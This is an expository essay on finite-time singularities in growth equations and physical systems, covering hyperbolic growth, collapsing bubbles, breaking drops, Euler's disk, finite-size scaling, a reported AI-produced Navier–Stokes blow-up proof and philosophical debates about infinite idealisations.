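# Finite-time singularities as signs of a change of regime: from physics and population to AI self-improvement

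## What it means for growth to reach infinity at a date

A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when the solution of an equation, or its rate of change, becomes infinite at a finite date. Equations with this property appear in the theory of fluids, the collapse of stars into black holes, the fracture of materials and the motion of a coin that spins to rest on a table. Researchers have also written growth equations of this type for world population, share prices and the abilities of AI systems. No count of people or computer chips can be infinite, so such a date needs interpretation. Didier Sornette, a physicist known for his work on crashes and ruptures, interprets it as a sign that the present regime, meaning the period in which one set of dynamics describes the system well, has to end by then.

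### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

Suppose that a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx

In the equation dx/dt = kx, the left side is the speed at which x changes, and k is a constant. The growth rate, which is the speed divided by the size, always equals k, as it does for savings at a fixed rate of interest. The solution is the exponential x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. At 2 percent a year, x doubles about every 35 years. It grows without limit, but its value is finite on every date.

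Now let the growth rate itself rise with x. The simplest way to do this is to raise x to a power above 1:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

The power 1 + ε is the growth exponent. The growth rate is now kx^ε, so a larger x grows at a higher percentage rate, which makes x larger still. A change of variable solves the equation in two lines. Let u = 1/x^ε, which shrinks towards zero as x grows. The chain rule gives du/dt = −εx^(−ε−1) × dx/dt, and when the right side of the growth equation replaces dx/dt, every power of x cancels:

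du/dt = −εk

So u falls along a straight line. It starts at 1/x₀^ε, loses εk in each unit of time, and hits zero after a time 1/(εkx₀^ε). When u is zero, x is infinite. And since kx₀^ε is simply the initial growth rate, written g₀, the date of the infinity, or critical time, is

t_c = 1/(εg₀)

The full solution is x = x₀(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/ε), and growth of this form is hyperbolic. With ε = 1 and an initial rate of 2 percent a year, the critical time lies 50 years ahead; with ε = 0.1 it lies 500 years ahead. However small ε is, the date is finite. (Readers who look for the formula in Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, will find ε on top of the fraction instead of underneath. That version is right only for ε = 1. For dx/dt = x³ with a start at 1, the true critical time is 1/2, while the printed formula gives 2.)

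The two kinds of growth look much alike early on. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 percent a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.71 | 500 |

### Doubling times, and when they add up to a date

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give an example in which the growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. A population of two grows at 2 percent a year and doubles after 34.65 years. The growth rate then jumps to 4 percent, so the next doubling takes half as long, 17.33 years. At 8 percent, the doubling after that takes 8.66 years. All the doublings together take 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) years. The sum in brackets, which is the one behind Zeno's paradox of the arrow, has infinitely many terms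 but equals exactly 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years.

Nearly all of the growth happens close to the critical time. After nine doublings the population is 1,024 and 69.16 years have passed, which leaves about seven weeks for infinitely many more doublings. By the same arithmetic, the population passes one million about seventy minutes before the critical time. A human population would stop following this pattern much earlier, since by the tenth line of Sornette and Cauwels's table it has to double in less than four weeks.

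With ε = 1 and the same 2 percent start, the smooth equation reaches infinity in 50 years. The stepped version takes 69.3 years because it keeps the growth rate constant during each doubling. In the smooth version, the first doubling takes 25 years and the next takes 12.5. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before it. With ε = 0.1, each doubling is only about 7 percent shorter than the last, but the total time is still finite.

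It would be natural to conclude that growth must blow up whenever its doubling times shrink towards zero. That is false, and the standard counterexample is

dx/dt = x log x

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate here is log x. Each doubling of x adds the same fixed amount to log x, so the growth rate climbs by equal steps, whereas in Sornette and Cauwels's example it doubles. The doubling times then shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that series has no finite sum. A quantity that obeys this equation squares itself at regular intervals: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. This is far faster than any exponential, and it never arrives at infinity.

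The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the general test. Write the growth equation as dx/dt = f(x), where f can be any function that stays positive (if it fell to zero somewhere, growth would stall there). To climb by a small amount dx takes a time dx/f(x). The time for the whole climb is the sum of these pieces:

t_c = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

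If the integral converges to a finite number, x blows up at that date. If the integral grows without limit, there is no such date. For f(x) = x² it equals 1/x₀. For f(x) = x it is a logarithm, which has no upper limit, and for f(x) = x log x it is the logarithm of a logarithm, which rises extraordinarily slowly but also has no limit. Ord works out a range of cases, among them these:

| f(x) | How x grows with time | Blow-up? |
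|---|---|---|
| x | exponentially | No |
| x log x | as the exponential of an exponential | No |
| x (log x)² | as the exponential of 1/(t_c − t) | Yes |
| x² | as 1/(t_c − t) | Yes |
| x³ | as 1/√(t_c − t) | Yes |
| e^x | as −log(t_c − t) | Yes |

In the last row of the table, where dx/dt = e^x, x has reached only about 16 when a ten-millionth of a unit of time remains, but it still reaches infinity when that time runs out.

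Inferring a blow-up from data is difficult for two reasons. First, in the family kx^(1+ε), all growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity, so a modeller who assumes that family will infer a singularity from any such growth. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. Second, the integral extends to infinite size, so its value depends on how f behaves at sizes that nobody has yet observed. Without a strong assumption about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a blow-up.

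### Why the date moves with the starting point

The hyperbolic growth equation dx/dt = kx^(1+ε) contains no date, and the time at which x becomes infinite depends on its starting value. With ε = 1, a population that starts twice as large reaches its singularity in half the time. By contrast, the solution of dx/dt = x/(10 − t), with t in years, becomes infinite in year 10 from any positive start, because the 10 is part of the equation. Mathematicians call a singularity whose date depends on the starting value movable; Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also use the word "spontaneous". Linear equations, in which x appears only to the first power, never have movable singularities.

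At any moment, the time remaining until the singularity is 1/ε divided by the current growth rate, so a shock that changes the growth rate shifts the date. Take the population that begins growing at 2 percent a year with ε = 1 and has doubled by year 25. If a plague then kills half of it, the population is back at its starting size with 50 years remaining, and the critical time moves from year 50 to year 75. Overestimating the growth rate by 10 percent makes the singularity seem about 10 percent closer than it is. A critical time fitted to data can therefore keep shifting as new data come in.

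### An infinite slope at a finite height

In all the blow-ups so far x itself becomes infinite. Sometimes only its slope does. Johansen and Sornette show this by altering the exponential. Start from the solution p = e^(rt), in which the growth rate r is constant, and put p itself in the place of r:

p = e^(tp)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives t = (log p)/p, the time at which p has a given value. At t = 0, p is 1. It is about 1.63 at t = 0.3 and 2.24 at t = 0.36. But (log p)/p reaches its maximum of 1/e (about 0.368) at p = e (about 2.718), and larger values of p correspond to earlier times. So the equation has no solution after t = 1/e, and the curve stops at a height of e.

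The slope of the curve becomes infinite at the end point, while p itself stays finite. The slope is p²/(1 − tp), and the denominator is zero at the end point, where tp = 1. Close to the end, the gap between p and e shrinks in proportion to √(t_c − t), so the slope of p grows as 1/√(t_c − t). More generally, when a quantity varies near the critical time as a constant plus a multiple of (t_c − t)^z, a negative z makes the value infinite, while a z between 0 and 1 leaves the value finite and makes the slope infinite. For the basic equation z is −1/ε, which is always negative, so its value becomes infinite. The distinction matters because a finite population or price at the critical time is at least a possible state of the world, even if the infinite speed of arrival is an idealisation.

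### Three readings of a blow-up

One can interpret a blow-up as a literal prediction, an artefact of the measurement scale, or a limit on where the equation holds.

The literal reading has serious defenders in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which implies that singularities form under reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports that some physicists and philosophers accept them as a surprising but consistent feature of the world. They can accept them partly because the most widely used definition doesn't require any quantity to be infinite. A spacetime is singular under this definition if it contains a path that ends, so that a particle on it would exist for only a finite time, which is odd but not contradictory. The literal reading is harder to defend for a growth equation. Johansen and Sornette call an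 infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth", and Ord is not sure that anyone who models AI progress believes in the infinity.

An infinity can come from the measuring scale, as it does at the horizon of a black hole. In 1916 the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published a solution of Einstein's equations for the space around a spherical mass. Terms in this solution become infinite at the centre and at a certain distance from it (LibreTexts, *Black Holes (Part 1)*). That distance marks the event horizon, the surface from behind which not even light escapes. Physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon comes from Schwarzschild's choice of coordinates and vanishes in others. The Institute of Art and Ideas essay *Einstein against black holes* compares it to the lines of longitude, which all meet at the poles although nothing unusual happens to the ground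 there. The infinity at the centre remains whatever the coordinates, because measures of curvature that do not depend on them also grow without limit there.

For a growing quantity, the counterpart of a change of coordinates is a change of scale. Taking logarithms does not remove the singularity, because if x goes to infinity at a certain date, so does log x. A scale with a finite maximum can remove it. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose that a machine fails on 10 percent of its tasks and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is then 100/(10 − t), with t in months, which is an exact hyperbola with a singularity at month 10. On a scale of the percentage of tasks completed successfully, the machine reaches 100 percent in that month, which is unusual but not paradoxical.

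The same change of variable works for every hyperbola, since u = 1/x^ε always falls linearly to zero. Whether the infinity is an artefact of the scale therefore depends on what zero would mean on the new one. A machine could have zero failures per task, but a population whose reciprocal is zero would still have infinitely many people, which is impossible on any scale.

The remaining possibility is that the equation stops being true before the critical time. Schwarzschild's solution is again a simple example. For the sun, its terms would become infinite about 3 kilometres from the centre, but the solution applies only to the empty space outside the sun, so the infinity has no physical significance. The electron is a more instructive example. In classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus loses energy and spirals inwards until the force on it becomes infinite. This infinity is a sign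 that classical physics fails there. In quantum mechanics, the atom has a lowest energy level, at which the electron stays on average a finite distance from the nucleus.

Physicists often hope that other singularities will turn out like the electron's. *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (Crowther and De Haro, 2021), a survey of how physicists treat the infinities in their theories, shows that this is only one option. Some physicists expect the infinity to disappear within existing theory once they add an ingredient that the simple solution left out. The equivalent for growth would be a braking term, too small to notice at first, that bends the curve towards a ceiling without any need for new dynamics. Others are indifferent to the infinity because they have independent reasons to think the equation fails at that scale.

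A demographer already knows that land and food are finite, so she learns nothing new from an equation in which the population becomes infinite at t_c. The date could still be informative if the equation stayed accurate until shortly before it, but whether it does depends on the people and the land, and can't be determined from the algebra.

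## How physical systems stop short of the infinity

In the laboratory, experimenters have followed collapsing bubbles, breaking drops and spinning discs to within a small fraction of a second of the critical time, when the solution of an idealised equation becomes infinite. In each case the cutoff is an effect that the equation leaves out, which is negligible at the start but grows until it dominates.

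### A collapsing bubble

In 1917 Lord Rayleigh calculated how an empty spherical cavity closes under the pressure of the water around it. As the cavity shrinks from radius R₀ to radius R, the outside pressure P does work equal to P times the lost volume, (4π/3)(R₀³ − R³). If the water has no friction and nothing can compress it, all this work turns into energy of motion. For water converging on a sphere that energy is 2πρR³v², where ρ is the density of water and v is the speed of the cavity's wall. Setting the two equal gives

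v² = (2P/3ρ)(R₀³/R³ − 1)

When R is small, the 1 no longer matters and v grows as R^(−3/2). The wall then reaches the centre at a finite date, and close to that date

R ∝ (t_c − t)^(2/5)

As the cavity collapses, its radius shrinks to zero and the speed of its wall goes to infinity as (t_c − t)^(−3/5), where t_c is the time at which the radius reaches zero. A cavity 50 micrometres in radius under atmospheric pressure collapses in about 4.5 microseconds.

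Real bubbles contain gas. When the collapse is too quick for heat to escape, the pressure of a gas such as argon rises as R^(−5), whereas the pressure the inrushing water can exert rises only as R^(−3), so even a tiny amount of gas must stop the collapse before R reaches zero. Rayleigh's formula also assumes that water is incompressible. It predicts that the wall of the 50-micrometre cavity reaches the speed of sound in water, about 1,480 metres per second, when the radius has shrunk to 1.6 micrometres. By then the assumption has failed, and the collapse loses energy to an outgoing shock wave. Only about 0.4 billionths of a second remain at that point, a ten-thousandth of the collapse time.

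Around 1990 Felipe Gaitan and Lawrence Crum found how to hold a single bubble in place with a sound wave, so that it swells and collapses once in every cycle. A typical bubble has a resting radius of 5 micrometres, swells to about 50, and shrinks to roughly half a micrometre, close to the size at which its argon atoms would be touching. It emits a flash of light at the end of each collapse, an effect called sonoluminescence. In 1997 Gompf and colleagues measured the length of the flashes as 60 to 250 trillionths of a second.

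The temperature is harder to measure, because the light from a bubble in water has a smooth spectrum without the lines that would identify its source. In 2005 Flannigan and Suslick used sulphuric acid instead of water, and the spectrum showed argon lines corresponding to a temperature of about 15,000 degrees, more than twice that of the sun's surface. A simple estimate gives a similar figure. If the argon loses no heat, its temperature rises as 1/R², so compression from 5 to 0.6 micrometres would take it from room temperature to about 20,000 degrees.

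After the flash, the bubble rebounds, and the next cycle of the sound wave repeats the process. The flash depends on the collapse staying nearly spherical. A bubble close to a solid wall instead folds in on itself and drives a jet of water at the wall, which is one way bubbles damage ship propellers.

### A drop that breaks off

When a drop falls from a tap, it draws out a neck of water behind it, and surface tension squeezes the neck. The squeezing pressure is about σ/h, where σ is the surface tension and h is the neck's radius, so it rises as the neck thins. The water's inertia and viscosity both slow the thinning. If only inertia mattered, σ/h would have to match ρ(h/τ)², where ρ is the water's density and τ = t_c − t is the time left before the neck breaks, and h would shrink as τ^(2/3). If only the viscosity η mattered, σ/h would match η/τ, and h would shrink in proportion to τ.

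In 1993 Jens Eggers showed that inertia and viscosity both matter close enough to the end, and that the neck then obeys a similarity solution, meaning that its profile keeps the same shape while its scale shrinks. Its smallest radius is

h ≈ 0.03 (σ/η) τ

whatever the shape of the drop at the start. The pressure in the neck becomes infinite at the critical time, and so does the speed of the liquid along it, which grows as 1/√τ. For water, this law applies only below about 14 nanometres, the length η²/(ρσ) at which viscosity catches up with inertia. Until then a water neck follows the two-thirds law. In glycerol the same length is more than two centimetres, so viscosity matters from the beginning. Shi, Brenner and Nagel photographed drops of glycerol and water in 1994 and found necks of the shape that Eggers had calculated. They also saw thinner necks sprouting from the first one, which they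 attributed to small disturbances.

Eggers's equations treat the liquid as continuous, but the surface of a real liquid fluctuates because its molecules are always moving. The fluctuations are about √(kT/σ) high, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and σ is the surface tension. For water at room temperature this is a quarter of a nanometre, roughly the size of a water molecule. In 2000, Moseler and Landman simulated a jet of propane a few nanometres wide, molecule by molecule. The jet broke at a neck shaped like two cones meeting at their tips, whereas the continuous equations give a long thread.

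No camera can film this stage in water, so in 2006 Hennequin and colleagues used a mixture whose surface tension is more than a million times lower, which makes the trembling large enough to see under a microscope. The mixture followed the ordinary equations until the width of its neck was about the height of the trembling, and then the random motion drove the break. It also formed fewer of the tiny satellite droplets that usually accompany a drop.

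The neck breaks, leaving two separate bodies of liquid. Eggers also found a solution for the time after t_c, in which the two tips spring back from each other. The flow before the break completely determines this solution. Molecular effects determine the flow only in the short interval between the two solutions.

Solids break in a comparable way. Sammis and Sornette, in *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes*, consider a rod that stretches slowly under a constant load. Its volume stays the same, so it thins as it lengthens, which raises the stress and makes it stretch faster. If the rate of stretching grows as the stress to the power μ, the cross-section shrinks as (t_c − t)^(1/μ) and reaches zero at the critical time t_c, when the stress becomes infinite. This time is proportional to the load to the power −μ, so with μ = 4, doubling the load cuts the rod's life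 to a sixteenth. A real rod snaps before its cross-section vanishes, usually at a local narrowing, which the model does not allow for because it assumes that the rod stays uniform. Sornette and Ide, in *Theory of self-similar oscillatory finite-time singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, study a more general version and think that the physically relevant cases are those in which the strain stays finite while its rate diverges.

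A crack under load is another example. It lengthens at a rate proportional to L^(p/2), where L is its length and p is a property of the material, typically between 2 and 5. In this equation, L becomes infinite in a finite time when p is above 2. The equation assumes that stress travels through the material instantly, but elastic waves carry it at a finite speed. As the crack speeds up, it leaves the slow regime and becomes a fast rupture, whose speed the waves limit. Sammis and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign of this transition.

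### A disc that spins to rest

A coin spinning on a table gradually tips over and rolls round on its edge, rattling at a rising pitch until it abruptly stops. Euler's disk, a steel toy about 7.5 centimetres across and 400 grams in weight, prolongs this motion and can roll for more than a minute. The mathematician Keith Moffatt published a short analysis of it in *Nature* in 2000.

When the angle α between the disc and the table is small, the point of contact runs round at a rate Ω = √(4g/aα), where a is the disc's radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. Hence Ω becomes infinite as the disc settles flat. The energy is (3/2)Mgaα, where M is the mass, so it falls to zero with the angle. The remaining question is how fast the disc loses energy. Moffatt proposed that the loss comes from air squeezed and sheared in the narrowing gap under the disc, at a rate proportional to 1/α². The angle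 then changes at a rate proportional to −1/α², which gives

α ∝ (t_c − t)^(1/3) and Ω ∝ (t_c − t)^(−1/6)

For the toy disc with a starting tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the calculated critical time is roughly a minute and a half, which is about right.

Other physicists soon disputed the role of the air. In 2000, Van den Engh, Nelson and Roach spun coins in a vacuum and found that they came to rest in nearly the same way as in air. Petrie, Hunt and Gray found much the same in 2002 with the toy disc at very low pressure, and Caps and colleagues concluded in 2004 that rolling and slipping on the surface cause most of the loss. If the disc loses a fixed amount of energy per unit of distance rolled, the loss rate is proportional to Ω, and therefore to α^(−1/2). The angle then shrinks as (t_c − t)^(2/3) and Ω grows as (t_c − t)^(−1/3).

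Moffatt replied that air must dominate eventually, because 1/α² grows faster than 1/√α as the angle shrinks. The mathematics is right, but it matters only if the disc reaches such small angles before something else stops it. Most measurements suggest that surface friction governs the motion that experimenters can follow. The dispute affects the exponent of the singularity but not whether the equations predict one. Any loss that grows as a power of 1/α, or even stays constant, brings the angle to zero in a finite time, with Ω infinite.

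Moffatt also estimated when his law must fail. The centre of the disc falls as its angle to the table shrinks, and gravity alone can't accelerate it downwards faster than g. His solution exceeds this limit in the last hundredth of a second or less, when the raised edge is a few tenths of a millimetre above the table. Contact becomes intermittent, and the disc drops flat and stops.

The quantity that would become infinite is Ω, the rate at which the point of contact moves round the rim, and it has grown little by then. With an exponent of 1/6, the remaining time has to shrink by a factor of a million for Ω to rise tenfold. Over the whole run under Moffatt's law, Ω goes from about 16 turns a second to roughly 100, while the metal itself hardly turns towards the end. A disc lying flat has no single point of contact, so Ω is no longer defined at the critical time. Sammis and Sornette call the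 disc a "more prosaic" example than the formation of black holes because it ends in such an ordinary state.

### A magnet of finite size

The infinity in a phase transition lies at a temperature instead of a date. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down and that have lower energy when neighbours agree. Heat disorders them. Above a critical temperature T_c the ups and downs balance, and below it one direction dominates. The susceptibility χ measures how strongly the grid responds to a weak outside magnetic field. In an infinite two-dimensional grid,

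χ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−γ), with γ = 7/4

so the response becomes infinite at T_c. The reason is that neighbouring magnets form patches that agree and swing together. The typical width of a patch, the correlation length ξ, also becomes infinite, as |T − T_c|^(−ν) with ν = 1.

A grid of L by L magnets can't hold a patch wider than L. Its susceptibility is an average over a finite number of arrangements, each with a weight that varies smoothly with temperature, so it has a finite value at every temperature. As T approaches T_c, the grid behaves like an infinite one until ξ is about as large as L. This happens when |T − T_c| is about L^(−1/ν), and putting this distance into the formula for χ gives the height of the peak:

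χ_max ∝ L^(γ/ν)

In two dimensions γ/ν is 7/4, so doubling the width of the grid multiplies the height of the peak by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. Doubling the width quadruples the number of magnets, so the factor could be at most 4, and only if all the magnets swung together. A grid 64 times as wide has a peak about 1,450 times as high and 1/64 as wide. In physics, rounding is the replacement of an infinite spike by a smooth peak, and finite-size scaling is the rule for how the peak changes with size.

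The rule holds for the whole curve near T_c. If one plots χ/L^(γ/ν) against (T − T_c)L^(1/ν), the curves for all grids that are not too small coincide. Researchers use this to measure the exponents of an infinite grid from simulations of modest ones. Philosophers disagree about whether this means the infinite grid explains anything about the finite ones.

In a three-dimensional crystal one centimetre wide, with about 30 million atoms along each side, size alone would round the peak only within about a trillionth of the critical temperature. Impurities and uneven temperatures blur the transition over a much wider range. Liquid helium is much purer, and its heat capacity has a sharp peak near 2.17 degrees above absolute zero, where it becomes a superfluid. On Earth, the weight of the liquid makes the pressure, and so the transition temperature, vary with depth. John Lipa and colleagues therefore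 measured helium aboard the Space Shuttle in 1992 and followed the peak to within a few billionths of a degree. On a later flight, they confined the helium to layers 57 micrometres thick and observed the rounding caused by size.

A magnet cooled at a steady rate reaches its critical temperature, T_c, at a predictable time. Time also limits its response, because large patches take longer to form than small ones. In the usual simulation of the two-dimensional model, where the magnets flip one at a time, the grid takes about 4.5 times as long to settle each time the patches double in width. A magnet cooled at any finite rate therefore falls out of balance before it reaches T_c. Its patches stop growing at a size that depends on the rate, so its response would stay finite even on an infinite grid.

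### Fluids that reach infinite speed

For bubbles, drops and discs, people had observed the event before anyone wrote down the singular equation. The Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid treated as continuous, came before any observation of a blow-up. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Viscosity smooths a flow out, so the answer was not obvious.

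On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, produced by AI agents running an unreleased model, that a smooth flow of a viscous fluid can develop a singularity in finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem. For every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a fluid at rest in motion so that its speed grows without bound as t approaches 1. The total energy stays finite. The Clay Institute's formulation of the problem allows an outside force of this kind.

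The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread as it speeds up. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, an account of the proof, Lei and Ren (2026) show that the top speed grows at least as fast as (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The vortex alone doesn't satisfy the equations because its momentum doesn't balance. An outside force that made up the difference would have to become infinite. The construction therefore adds many small, rapidly oscillating pulses. The shear of the vortex amplifies each pulse before viscosity damps it, and on average the pulses carry the missing momentum. Repeated corrections reduce the remaining imbalance until the outside force is smooth through the critical time, t = 1. The speed becomes infinite at a single point (*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes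 equations*, 2026).

OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gives mathematicians confidence, subject to further scrutiny. Lean checks only that the code proves the statement typed into it, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. Lei and Ren's account suggests that specialists can follow the argument,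 although they wrote it as an exposition, not a referee's report. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing BBC News, reported that humans had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as a recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem is therefore probably right, but human verification is incomplete.

A flow that blows up with no outside force would be a stronger result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic claimed one on 20 November in a 79-page paper. Others cannot fully check it until Buckmaster and Alpöge release the numerical data file that a key step depends on. For Euler's equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, Chen and Hou had already proved a blow-up without any force, as *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without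 forcing* (2026) recounts. Their theorem is for a cylinder with a solid wall, and the wall is essential to it.

Even if OpenAI's proof is correct, real water can't move infinitely fast. OpenAI describes the singularity as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid, beyond which one would have to track individual particles. We can roughly estimate where the breakdown would occur because, in the construction, the fluid's speed multiplied by the core's radius stays nearly constant. If this product is about equal to water's kinematic viscosity, a millionth of a square metre per second, the fluid in the core reaches the speed of sound when the core's radius is 0.7 nanometres, making it a few molecules across. If the product is a thousand times larger, the fluid reaches that speed at a radius of 0.7 micrometres. Water still behaves as a continuous fluid at that scale, but the equations' assumption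 that it is incompressible no longer holds.

A correct proof would show that solutions of the incompressible equations do not always satisfy the assumptions behind those equations, but not that such a vortex ever forms in a river or a pipe. The theorem guarantees one suitable force for each viscosity, and that force depends on a precise cancellation between very large terms. The proof would leave open whether ordinary stirring comes close to that force, whether a slightly different force would also produce a blow-up, and what the water would do after the critical time, when the equations no longer determine the flow.

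### What was left of each infinity

| System | What becomes infinite in the equation | What cuts it off | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Speed of the wall | Gas pressure and sound | A peak of heat and a flash, then a rebound |
| Drop | Pressure and speed in the neck | Motion of molecules | The drop separates |
| Rod or crack | Stress, or length of the crack | Local narrowing, or the speed of elastic waves | The solid breaks |
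| Disc | Rolling rate | Loss of steady contact | The disc stops |
| Finite magnet | Susceptibility | Size of the sample | A finite peak that grows with size |

Only the drop, the rod and the crack undergo a lasting change at the critical time, so it is fair to say that the singularity marked a real event for them. The bubble and the magnet pass through a large but finite peak. The disc also has a peak, but it is small, and an observer notices only that the disc stops. The table omits the proven or claimed blow-ups in fluids because nobody has observed the flows they describe.

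The height of a peak depends on the exponent and on how late the cutoff acts. Each time the time left before the critical time shrinks by a factor of 100, the speed of Rayleigh's bubble wall rises about 16-fold, while the rolling rate of Moffatt's disc little more than doubles. Both quantities become infinite at the critical time in the equations, but in real systems the bubble wall's speed can increase far more than the disc's rolling rate before the cutoff.

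In these experiments, the flash, the break and the halt happen almost exactly at the predicted critical time, because the bubble, the drop and the disc follow their equations for all but about the last ten-thousandth of the time, or less. The equations hold for so long because the effects they neglect are tiny at the start. The gas in a sonoluminescing bubble, for example, begins the collapse at about a thousandth of the outside pressure. The same energy calculation with the gas included shows that if the gas began at a tenth of the outside pressure, the bubble would rebound at a little over a third of its starting radius, and its wall would never move faster than 16 metres per second.

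## Whether an infinity in a model can inform us about a finite system

When the solution to a forecaster's equation becomes infinite at a future date, she wants to know whether anything will happen then. Unlike the physicists who study drops and discs, she has not seen the outcome. Philosophers of physics have argued about a closely related question, mostly using the examples of magnets and boiling water, where the infinity appears only in a model with infinitely many particles.

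### Batterman's case for the infinity

Robert Batterman set out his position in the book *The Devil in the Details* (2002) and developed it in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004). He starts from a puzzle about changes such as boiling, which thermodynamics represents as a kink or a jump in a curve. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of particles, calculates the same curve from a sum with one positive exponential term for each possible arrangement of the particles. A finite sum of such terms always gives a smooth curve. A kettle holds a finite number of molecules, so its curve can't have a kink or a jump even though the water boils.

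The philosopher Craig Callender concluded that people take thermodynamics too seriously when they read the kink literally. Batterman argues instead that boiling is a real discontinuity, so a faithful description needs a kink, and a very steep smooth curve is not enough: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." Since only the infinite model has a kink, he concludes that the explanation needs that model.

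Batterman also relies on the similarity solution for a breaking drop. Close to the break, the neck's own width is the only length that can influence its shape, so drops that start out very different end up looking alike. A simulation that follows every molecule of one drop reproduces that drop without explaining why the others look like it. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), Batterman therefore calls the treatment of the liquid as continuous "explanatorily ineliminable". He acknowledges that the final shape depends on the starting conditions when the drop is far less viscous than the fluid around it.

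Even if Batterman is right about drops, he starts from an observed break and arrives at a singular equation that describes it. A forecaster has to start from a singular equation and infer a break that nobody has observed, and Batterman's argument doesn't justify that step. The spinning disc also has a singular equation, and it merely stops. Batterman has also softened his claim that real systems contain singularities. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, quotes him as preferring, by 2010, to speak of a "qualitative change in the system at a given scale".

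### Butterfield's reply

Jeremy Butterfield accepts that one can deduce a true kink only from the infinite model. He argues that this does not make the infinite model physically real, because a weaker version of the same behaviour already occurs in finite systems.

His simplest example is a graph that stays at −1 up to the point −1/N, rises in a straight line to +1 at 1/N, and stays there. The graph is continuous for every finite N, but in the limit of infinite N it jumps at zero. This looks mysterious if one asks only whether the graph has a jump, because the answer switches from no to yes at infinity. The mystery goes away when one looks at the graph's height, since with N at a million the graph differs from its limit only within a millionth of zero. A magnet behaves in much the same way when an outside field reverses. The more atoms it has, the more steeply its magnetisation flips, and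 the flip is abrupt for practical purposes at a finite number of atoms. On this view, physicists may use the infinite model because it is convenient and accurate enough.

Butterfield adds that a model usually becomes unrealistic before it reaches the limit. As a Newtonian roulette wheel spins faster, relativity eventually matters. As a gas gains molecules at constant density, it eventually becomes so large that gravity matters. The behaviour of interest has to appear well before the model becomes unrealistic.

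The disagreement is about whether a close approximation is good enough, and for a forecast it is. It makes no difference to someone waiting for a kettle to boil whether the curve has a true kink or a rise too steep for any instrument to resolve. Batterman's point about explanation could still hold, since a model may best explain why many systems behave alike without being true of any of them. But a forecaster has to ask what happens at sizes the system can reach.

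### Norton's distinction

John Norton traces much of the trouble to confusion between two ways scientists use a limit. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), he defines an approximation as an inexact description of the real system, and an idealisation as a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one. For example, a stone falling through thin air at first has a speed of nearly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time it has been falling. Describing its speed as gt is an approximation. Comparing it to a stone falling in a vacuum introduces an idealisation, which is harmless here because the second stone's speed is exactly gt.

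The infinite system may not exist. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. Zero is a good approximation for a huge sphere, but there is no infinite sphere, since every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre. In other cases the infinite system exists but has the wrong properties. If one keeps stretching a sphere of radius 1 along one axis, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the infinitely long ellipsoid is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Norton also shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start to move with no cause, which no finite chain can do. When an infinite system conflicts with the finite ones, physicists add conditions to the infinite system until the conflict is gone.

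Norton points out that a true jump in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter. He argues that the successful calculations about phase transitions do not need an infinite magnet, because they use only approximations, the limits of properties of finite systems. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton (2012) makes the same point about the reversible processes of thermodynamics, which approximate processes that take very long but finite times, not a process that takes forever.

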